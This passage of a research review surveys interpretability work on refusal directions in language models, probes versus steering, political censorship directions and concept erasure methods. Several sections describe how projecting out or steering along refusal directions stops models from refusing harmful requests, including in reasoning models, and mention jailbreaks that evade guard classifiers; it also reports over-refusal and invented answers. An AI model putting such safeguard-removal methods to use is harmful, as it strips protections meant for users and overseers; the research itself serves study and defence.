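at every such layer. Here x is the normal activation and x₋μ is the activation the model reaches when μ has been projected out all along, so the comparison includes indirect effects from earlier layers.

Adding a penalty for violating these equations produced several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the mean difference and of each other. Each new direction was generally less effective than the last, though all did considerably better than random vectors. In the one model where combinations were tested, removing more of the independent directions together stopped more refusals, with diminishing returns. Combining mean-difference directions from different layers did not produce this gain, which suggests that the independent directions carry different information relevant to refusal.

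The independent directions could be separate inputs to a single decision to refuse, so finding them does not show that the model makes several. In the example with the sum, removing one coordinate leaves the reading along the other unchanged, provided that no later layer mixes them, but the model still has one rule that adds them up. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they say may have kept their search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their penalty measured independence only at the last token of the prompt.

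### Refusing for different reasons

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as being unable to draw a picture or not having a document the user forgot to attach. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, and one contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four covered requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it cannot do, leave out necessary information, or have no definite answer. For each category, Joad and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

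In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but varied widely. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular (−0.06). The categories fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests the model cannot sensibly answer.

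Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60°, is far higher than chance would usually produce. If 11 directions all had cosines of 0.5 with each other, each would lie only about 42° from their average. They would share a large common component, and each would also have a large component of its own.

Joad and colleagues got similar results when they steered along each direction. They used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each. Strong steering made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The other two models behaved similarly for most directions, though steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests had essentially no effect. They conclude that the directions all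 control the same trade-off, in which refusal of harmless prompts rises along with refusal of harmful ones.

Agreement at such strengths is weak evidence that the directions act through a common mechanism, because a model that refuses everything gets the same scores whichever direction caused it. The effects differed more with weaker steering. Gemma still refused 91–99% of harmful prompts for every direction, but its refusal of harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to the non-safety directions moving the model more gradually along the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

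Removing directions revealed clearer differences. Projecting out a direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals in most of the safety categories. In the four non-safety categories, the models usually still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests, although for incomplete requests the rate fell to 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The experimenters chose test requests that Gemma always refused, so the results are easiest to interpret for Gemma, which still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the non-safety categories. Some kinds of refusal therefore don't require a safety direction.

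Removing a direction built from a single category also had little effect when tested across all categories together. In Gemma, removing the most effective one turned 14% of refusals into answers, and most of the others turned less than 4%. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction built from a mixture of sources turned 70–87% of refusals into answers across the three models. These are the best results from several mixing methods and random draws. One simple method averaged only 35–46% over five draws, so choosing a direction by its effect matters here too.

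The directions also affect the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this with requests for Gemma's hidden instructions, which Gemma normally refuses by mentioning that it is a language model. Adding a direction derived from harmful requests did not stop the refusals, but it made them mention danger and illegality. Such safety vocabulary rose from 2.6 to 10.4 words or phrases per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when random directions of the same size were added.

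Khindkar and Povarova also used a sparse autoencoder to isolate a few hundred features associated with each of these two kinds of refusal. Removing the features for harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and did not affect refusals to reveal instructions. Removing the features for questions about the model itself cut refusals to reveal instructions from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Much of that second drop occurred because the model gave evasive replies instead of formal refusals, and it revealed little more than before.

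Activating the same features was rarely enough to cause refusal. Setting the harmful-content features to values typical of refused requests made the model refuse 16% of 50 ordinary questions. Doing the same with the features for questions about the model made it refuse 14%. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect is real, but it is far smaller than when Arditi and colleagues added a whole direction. This may be partly because setting features to typical values is a gentler intervention than adding a direction. The prompt sets were also small, with 10 to 20 prompts per category for the removal tests.

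Differences in subject matter can make knowledge-based and safety-based refusals look more distinct than they are. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which no model can know, and another for the number of a real private person, which a model should not give out. The other two were similar questions that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

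The figure for Gemma 2 9B was 0.71. In the same model, Joad and colleagues had found cosines of only 0.13–0.31 between their core safety direction and the four non-safety ones. The comparison is rough because the categories and layers differ, but it suggests that some of the variety in earlier results came from differences in topic rather than in refusal.

Son and colleagues still found a difference between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, so a detector trained on "I don't know" responses would not reliably catch refusals of harmful requests. Son and colleagues suggest that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse and later layers specify why.

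Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be more varied still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more dimensions for these refusals than for harmful requests. Some of that variation may not affect whether the model refuses, so the result doesn't prove that more directions control these refusals, but it makes it less likely that removing one direction would cleanly fix over-refusal.

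### The opening words of a refusal

Such different refusals may have so much in common inside the model because developers train models on refusals that begin in much the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with public training data. During training, the first word of each example refusal pushes the model's activations in some direction. If most refusals start with the same few words, these pushes are mostly in similar directions, and refusal becomes concentrated in a few dimensions. Labunets found that the updates from these first words accounted for the refusal direction. A possible defence is to train on refusals with more varied openings, which could spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove.

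Kazei's experiments suggest that a refusal direction may control little more than the opening words of a response. In Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all the refusals studied began with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or a similar phrase. When the model would otherwise have made up an answer, pushing its activations along the probe's direction produced a refusal opening 97% of the time, but an actual refusal only 30% of the time. In the other cases, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced actual refusals about as often.

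Kazei also compared the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder feature and with a direction trained to make refusal openings more likely. The three directions were 50° to 81° apart, but each led to refusals in about a third of cases. All three seem to work by changing the first word, which would explain why such different directions have the same effect.

Safety refusals may be firmer once they have begun, as the full refusal in the yoga example suggests. But a response can open like a refusal without being one, which matters for how experimenters measure success. Wollschläger and colleagues, for instance, tested whether adding a direction induces refusal by looking for typical refusal phrases, so a model that says it cannot help and then helps would count as having refused.

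### Models that reason in writing

All of this assumes that whether the model refuses is determined before it starts to answer. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then generate the answer based partly on those steps. Projecting a direction out of the activations does not delete text the model has already written.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and steered it away from refusal under different conditions.

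| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| None | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning helped sustain the refusal, since steering worked much better without it. Reasoning written under steering led the model to comply in nearly half of cases, even after the steering had stopped. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on both its activations and its written reasoning.

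This doesn't make the model much safer against someone who holds its weights. A reasoning model normally writes its own reasoning, so the condition with 94% compliance is the closest to ordinary use. The experiment covers only one model, and Yang and colleagues did not establish which parts of the reasoning produce the effect.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is a stronger counterexample. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests three refusal directions on a varied set of harmful requests. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one taken from the end of the reasoning turned none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model produced incoherent text.

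The paper shows that three reasonable candidate directions fail to remove refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, which is weaker than its conclusion that no single direction does. In other models, results depended heavily on which candidate was used, and Wollschläger and colleagues got better results by training a direction than by averaging activations. A similar search on GPT-OSS-20B might succeed. Until someone tries it, this model is the best evidence that refusal can be spread too widely for one direction to control.

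### What remains of the single direction

The claim that intervening on a single direction can control refusal has held up fairly well. In most of the open chat models tested, someone with white-box access can find a direction that causes refusal when added and stops most refusals of harmful requests when removed. Many other directions would also work, so no single one is "the" refusal direction. Finding a good one usually requires searching among candidates using their measured effects, and removing it may leave other kinds of refusal in place. The tested models have at most 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading proprietary models.

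Models do not represent refusal with a single direction. Refusals on different grounds have overlapping but distinct directions, several directions can influence refusal without changing each other, and reasoning models keep part of the decision in the text they generate. The evidence best fits an account in which several signals contribute to a largely shared tendency to refuse. One direction can then control the outcome without capturing everything the model represents about refusal, just as changing one number can change a sum.

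Premise 2 therefore holds for directions selected for their effect on refusal, but not necessarily for a direction trained only to detect harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues say that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

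## Cases where detection gives little or no control

If the direction that Arditi and colleagues found represents harm, then removing it stops refusals because the model's refusals depend on that representation. A probe's accuracy can't establish such a dependence, because a probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. Some probes even score perfectly on their training examples when the activations contain no information about the labels.

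### What a probe's accuracy proves

Memorising is the simplest way for a probe to succeed without finding anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

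| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer can learn more complicated rules, and it scores very slightly higher on the real task. But it learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks more informative. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to identify.

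*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which is a poor stand-in for learning a language. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes than for measuring how much a model represents.

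Safety researchers mostly use linear probes, which do fairly well on Hewitt and Liang's test, but the researchers often have very few examples. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank shows that a probe's high accuracy can then be misleading. He studied political censorship in nine open models, eight of them Chinese, using 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet and 24 matched questions on other subjects. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested in all nine models. However, in Qwen3-8B, the same kind of probe also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology, and it reached 100% training accuracy at nearly every layer after Frank randomly shuffled the 48 labels.

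The probe can fit the shuffled labels because it has 4,096 weights and only 48 labels to fit. For example, suppose two activations have two coordinates each, (1, 2) and (3, 1). The weights (−0.6, 0.8) give them scores of 1 and −1, and the weights (0.2, 0.4) give both a score of 1. Reversing the signs of either set of weights reverses the signs of its scores, so some set of weights fits each of the four possible labellings. Likewise, some set of weights fits any labelling of 48 activations with 4,096 coordinates, as long as none of the activations is a weighted sum of the others.

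Testing the probe on questions it hasn't seen solves this problem. Accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, but was 73–100% across eight models with the true labels. In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 94% and 100%, so these models represent something like political sensitivity in general. The exact figures are less reliable, because Frank picked the best layers after seeing the results and some topics had only two questions. GLM-4-9B, for example, scored 95% at its best layer but averaged 79% over a range of layers chosen in advance.

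Testing on unseen examples can still mislead if they share vocabulary with the training data. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace computed mean-difference directions for harmful requests in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. AUROC on new requests was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random, apparently because certain words distinguished the harmful requests. When a language model rewrote the test requests in different words, AUROC dropped to roughly 0.6–0.8 for the early snapshots but remained high for the finished model. The finished model therefore seems to represent more than vocabulary, but a test without the reworded requests would not have shown this difference.

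These early directions are also a clear case of detection without control. The direction from the start of training separated harmful from harmless requests well, even in the activations of later snapshots. But directions from the earliest snapshots did not reliably change refusal in the finished model, even when rescaled to a suitable size.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that the model does not necessarily use it.

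### The same topic, different answers

Frank divides the process of answering a question into three stages. In detection, the model's activations represent a concept. Routing is the learned process that determines how the model responds to that concept, such as by answering, refusing or giving a slanted account. Generation produces the text. Frank infers routing from how models behave under intervention and presents it as a useful description, without claiming that a separate component carries it out.

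The main evidence is that models with similar probe accuracy behave very differently. The table shows each model's probe accuracy on held-out topics and how it answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. People reviewed 32 answers per model, and an answer could belong to several categories.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Most common kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda (94%) |
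| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.8% | Propaganda (78%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate (88%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasive (59%) |

The probe figures come from a different set of questions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, nobody could guess the last column from the middle one. Even a single model can treat the same topic in different ways. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B is closer to having detection and nothing else, since probes recognise sensitive topics in its activations but it almost never refuses to discuss them. (Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data.)

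Frank tested whether the detected concept affects behaviour by computing a mean-difference direction for political sensitivity and projecting it out in four models. In GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, refusals disappeared and the models did not substitute false events for real ones. Frank concludes that these models had kept the knowledge and that removing the direction lifted the censorship.

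This conclusion rests on small numbers. Before the intervention, the three models refused only two to five of 48 questions. When people rated 32 answers from before the intervention and 32 from after it, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four. A direction computed from a broader set of political questions had much less effect on refusal than one computed from questions about Tiananmen alone. The results suggest that the direction has some influence on censorship, but they don't show that removing it reliably produces accurate answers.

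Qwen3-8B also stopped refusing, but it gave false answers. It substituted Pearl Harbor for the events at Tiananmen Square, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political episode in 1950s China. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. The paper's headline figure of 72% invented answers also includes those that lost the topic altogether. Some of the damage may come from too strong an intervention, since the sample covers a range of strengths and 19% of the answers were garbled. But removing a direction for ordinary safety refusals produced no wrong events in 48 answers, so the political direction probably encoded facts about the topics as well as their sensitivity.

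For someone trying to extract information, the Qwen3-8B result would be a failure, because the intervention controlled whether the model refused but the answers the model gave instead were mostly useless. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have recorded a complete success.

A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for the parts of the network that turn detection into refusal. In three models, a few components responded to the sensitive content, and others in later layers strengthened a signal towards refusal. The process was spread across components, and in one of the models, disabling the component that seemed to start it stopped none of the refusals in a test of 30 prompts. The paper gives stronger evidence than the first one that routing is a real step in the computation, but this evidence comes mostly from small effects on internal measurements.

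### Separating harm from refusal

Censorship is a convenient test case because models differ widely in how they answer. Harmful requests are harder to study because nearly all well-behaved chat models refuse them. Suppose that activations have one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, each either 0 or 1. Harmful requests lie at (1, 1), because the model refuses them, and harmless requests lie at (0, 0). The difference between the two means is (1, 1), an even mixture of the two concepts. A probe that reads only harm and a probe that reads only refusal are both 100% accurate on this data. They give different results only for harmful requests that the model answers, at (1, 0), and harmless requests that it refuses, at (0, 1).

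Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both of these unusual kinds of request. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers chat software adds to show where the user's turn ends. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which average the unusual requests were closer to.

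Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The pattern held in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also found that harmless requests which a model wrongly refuses lie among the harmless requests it answers.

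*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an alternative explanation for the second grouping. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, and the model might answer some harmful requests because those activations wrongly represent them as harmless. The grouping alone cannot rule this out.

Simple steering doesn't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests.

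Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. After each request, they added the question of whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful answer, and "No" normally opens a refusal. They illustrate the results with requests about making a cake and making a bomb.

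| Request | Reply without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed the model's stated judgement, both from harmful to harmless and from harmless to harmful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction changes the reply without changing the judgement behind it. The cake example is weak evidence for this, because a push towards the word "No" would hide any change in the judgement. The bomb example is more informative because, if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. It produced "No" instead, which suggests that the direction promotes words of refusal regardless of their meaning in context.

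In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that replying "No" to this question isn't really refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words that usually go with refusal. They expected that a model free to reply in its own words would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give a reply amounting to "No". In Kazei's experiments with small models, steering often changed the opening words but not the substance, which also suggests a shallow effect.

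The harmfulness direction therefore gives some control, but it seems better at increasing refusal than reducing it, at least in Maruyama and Pace's Olmo experiments. Without steering, the finished model refused about 32% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Adding the direction raised refusal to very high rates, in some cases close to 100%, while subtracting it reduced refusal only modestly. In Olmo, the direction is close to sufficient for refusal but far from necessary, which helps a defender more than an attacker. The result needs replication because it comes from an informal report on one model, and Maruyama and Pace did not separate harm from refusal in their data the way Zhao and colleagues did.

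Harm is only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares refusal with moral judgement, also in Olmo 3 7B. Probes read moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training snapshots tested, including some from long before the model learned to refuse. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% of requests to none, but the score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75) and probes still read moral content perfectly.

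A second experiment copied parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how much the model's moral judgements and refusals changed. Judgements changed more as more of the moral content was copied, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level that a single harm direction produced. Roughly three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content. Even an excellent probe for moral content in this model would therefore mostly read information that doesn't affect refusal. The result may be specific to Olmo, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B appeared to depend on broader moral content.

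Zhao and colleagues used the separation to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies requests by whether their activations group with those of harmful or harmless requests. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, so Latent Guard can catch them even when the model doesn't refuse. On prompts that use persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to spot unsafe content. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed. That training targeted the models' replies, so it doesn't show whether the detector would work on a model trained specifically to defeat it.

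Latent Guard suggests that a gap between detection and control can be good for safety. If the model represented harm and refusal along the same direction, anything that suppressed refusal would also disable the harm detector.

### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

The harmfulness direction at least changes refusal in the expected way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues studied two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found a detector whose direction doesn't have the expected effect, and they try to measure the gap between detection and control as the angle between the detection direction and the control direction.

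The first was a matter of formatting. When asked for data in a format called JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code fences, marks that make text display as a block of code. To find a direction for this, Galeone and colleagues used the model's output vocabulary. At its final step, a language model scores every token by taking the dot product of the activation h with a vector u belonging to that token (again leaving out a rescaling step). Subtracting the vector for a fence from the vector for the opening bracket of plain JSON gives a direction d:

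d = u(bracket) − u(fence)

h·d = score(bracket) − score(fence)

The reading along d is therefore the model's preference for plain JSON over a fence. Adding a·d to the final activation raises that preference by a times the squared length of d, so the same vector can be used to measure the preference and to change it. Galeone and colleagues added d somewhat earlier in the network, where the formula is only a rough guide. On simple arithmetic questions, this still removed the fences from every answer, and the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

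The second behaviour was making things up. The researchers asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly on questions held out of its training (AUC 1.000, the same measure as AUROC), yet Gemma invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. The probe may partly be detecting how unusual the names are, because the size of the name's embedding, before any layer has processed it, was enough for 83% accuracy. On the other hand, one part of the network also distinguished obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly.

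The team built the control direction by subtracting the vectors of words that often open an ordinary answer from those of words that often open a refusal. They identify it with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, although they derived it from the vocabulary rather than by comparing activations. They then built two detection directions and compared each with the control direction.

| Detection direction | Cosine with control direction | Effect of adding it |
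|---|---|---|
| From the vocabulary (cautious minus confident openings) | 0.12 | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Mean difference (invented minus real) | −0.06 | Fewer refusals, more invention |

Both directions separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they are nearly at right angles to each other (cosine 0.11). The paper's main result is a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83°, but that figure is for the detector that partly works as a control. The mean difference is more troubling because it's the standard method and detects perfectly, yet it makes the problem worse. The worst-case argument for the mean difference doesn't apply here, because Gemma mostly answers invented and real questions in the same confident way, so whatever it acts on barely predicts the labels.

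Galeone and colleagues trace the failure to the last part of the network, where a tendency to copy the name in the question dominates. For the question about Norlandia, the model at that point predicted "Nor" as the next token with about 99% probability. Removing the component along the detection direction barely changed the prediction. The signal that the place doesn't exist was large compared with readings along random directions, but the rest of the activation was typically about 12 times larger and had far more influence on the output.

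Rotating the vocabulary-based detector by 15° towards the control direction worked better. It raised refusals from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on more plausible ones, and caused one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. The experiment used to choose 15° had only 20 invented and 20 real questions, too few to show that this angle is better than others.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and control directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, so it can't be used to check a detector without running the model. When they built a detector for formatting from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the formatting control, just as the mean difference for invented entities was nearly perpendicular to its control. Yet formatting is easy to steer. The angle for formatting appears to be zero only if the same vector is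 used as both detector and control. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so there is no single angle to measure.

The angle doesn't predict behaviour across models either. The cosine between the two vocabulary directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, but Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented things, while the Gemma models mostly made up answers. Part of the overlap comes from the choice of words, because the researchers used the same word lists for each model and both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The". The similar cosines may therefore be weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

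The two behaviours did differ in how well the control direction worked as a detector. The formatting direction detects formatting almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction distinguishes invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This difference may help explain what makes steering work, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. Most experiments also used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, the models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest resisted steering. The study is good evidence that perfect detection can come without control, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

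### How close a direction is to the reply

These cases fit a rough pattern in which directions close to the output decision tend to control it, while directions that record a property of the input may or may not. The formatting direction is the most extreme case because it consists of the vectors that determine the next token. The refusal direction from the end of the prompt is also close to the decision, because the model's next step is to begin its reply. The directions for moral content and for invented names record properties of the input, so they affect the reply only if later computation uses them.

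A direction in a late layer may have little influence on the model's decision. In Gemma, the signal for invented names grew through the later layers and was strong near the end of the network, but it had almost no effect on the next token. A direction's influence depends on how much of the remaining computation uses it, and only an intervention can measure that.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports the same gap between detection and control outside safety, in a gambling experiment with a Gemma model. It tests whether the model's risk-taking depends on whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper. A linear direction distinguished the two cases and generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices. Weak steering is unlikely to explain this, because steering the opposite way didn't produce the opposite effect either.

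A single detector can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. It ranks the features by how closely they match the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they influence the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of features. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. In this model, the probe's direction helps somewhat to identify what controls the answer, but most of the features that it weights heavily are of little use for control.

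A probe's confidence doesn't help predict where steering will work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors on medical questions that a probe could detect but steering could not correct. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. The probe could still be useful without steering, because a system can decline to answer when the probe detects a likely error.

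The pattern has exceptions. Harmfulness is a property of the input, yet adding its direction to a model's activations causes refusal, presumably because safety training taught models to act on it. Kazemi and colleagues (2026), cited by Galeone and colleagues, found that single neurons in seven models could detect harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated classifier and could also control whether the model refused. Premise 2 can therefore be true of one harmfulness detector and false of another that is equally accurate.

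## What it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure means changing representations so that nobody can predict a concept from them. A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one to stear along or the wrong one to remove. The methods come from fairness research, where researchers took about seven years to work out exactly which direction to remove.

### Removing gender from word vectors

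Before modern language models, many systems represented each word by one fixed vector, learned from the words that often occur near it. Differences between these vectors often capture relationships: "man" minus "woman", for example, is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic also reproduces stereotypes, including the one in their title. Their vectors were learned from Google News articles, and researchers were already using such vectors in web search and CV processing.

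Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotypes but keep gender where it is part of a word's meaning, as in "queen". They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and found the single direction that best accounted for all ten differences. They then projected this direction out of the vectors for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse".

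Much of the gender stereotype remained after the projection. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used an algorithm to sort the vectors of the 1,000 supposedly neutral words with the strongest gender associations into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' gender associations 99.9% of the time before the projection and 92.5% of the time afterwards. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

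### Guarded against which classifier?

These results showed that a stricter test of erasure was needed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed one that is defined relative to a family of classifiers. A set of vectors is guarded with respect to a family if no classifier in it predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common class. If the family contains all linear classifiers, the vectors are linearly guarded.

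A nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept from vectors guarded only against linear classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that the concept can be recovered even from the labels that a multiclass linear classifier assigns to such vectors. Protection against every classifier requires the vectors to be statistically independent of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to approach this independence by training a neural network to do the erasing.

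The paper that introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also defines erasure relative to a family of predictors, but measures their success by expected loss instead of accuracy. A representation is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This covers the loss that logistic regression minimises but not the error rate, which isn't convex.

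A one-coordinate example shows the difference. Suppose every activation in class A is at 0, while class B's are at −1 three-quarters of the time and at 3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight. But the rule "B if the coordinate is below −0.5" is correct 87.5% of the time when the classes are equally common. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, since some linear scores can still rank the classes correctly when their averages are equal. Linear guardedness in LEACE's sense therefore protects against probes trained in the usual way, but not against every possible threshold.

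### Removing one probe after another

*Null It Out* erases a concept using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the direction of the classifier's weights out of the vectors, so that classifier can no longer predict the concept. It repeats both steps on the projected vectors until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

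Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors from which a linear classifier could identify gender associations with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "she" and "he". Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions.

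The two-coordinate example suggests another reason why INLP needs so many rounds. The class averages there are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), each class has the covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and the best probe reads along w = (1, −0.8) with 80% accuracy. The difference between the averages is δ = (1, 0), and projecting out w turns it into

δ − (δ·w / w·w) w = (1, 0) − (1/1.64)(1, −0.8) ≈ (0.39, 0.49)

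The classes still differ. Everything that remains lies along (0.8, 1), the direction perpendicular to the probe. Along this direction, the class averages are 0.4 and −0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.71, so each average lies 0.23 standard deviations from the threshold. A new probe is therefore 59% accurate.

The first round also moved part of the concept into the second coordinate. That coordinate had the same average in both classes before the projection, and the probe used it only to cancel noise. Afterward, its class averages differ by 0.49. A second round of INLP removes the remaining direction. This erases the concept but sets every activation to (0, 0), even though the class averages originally differed in only one coordinate.

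### Finding the direction that ends the search

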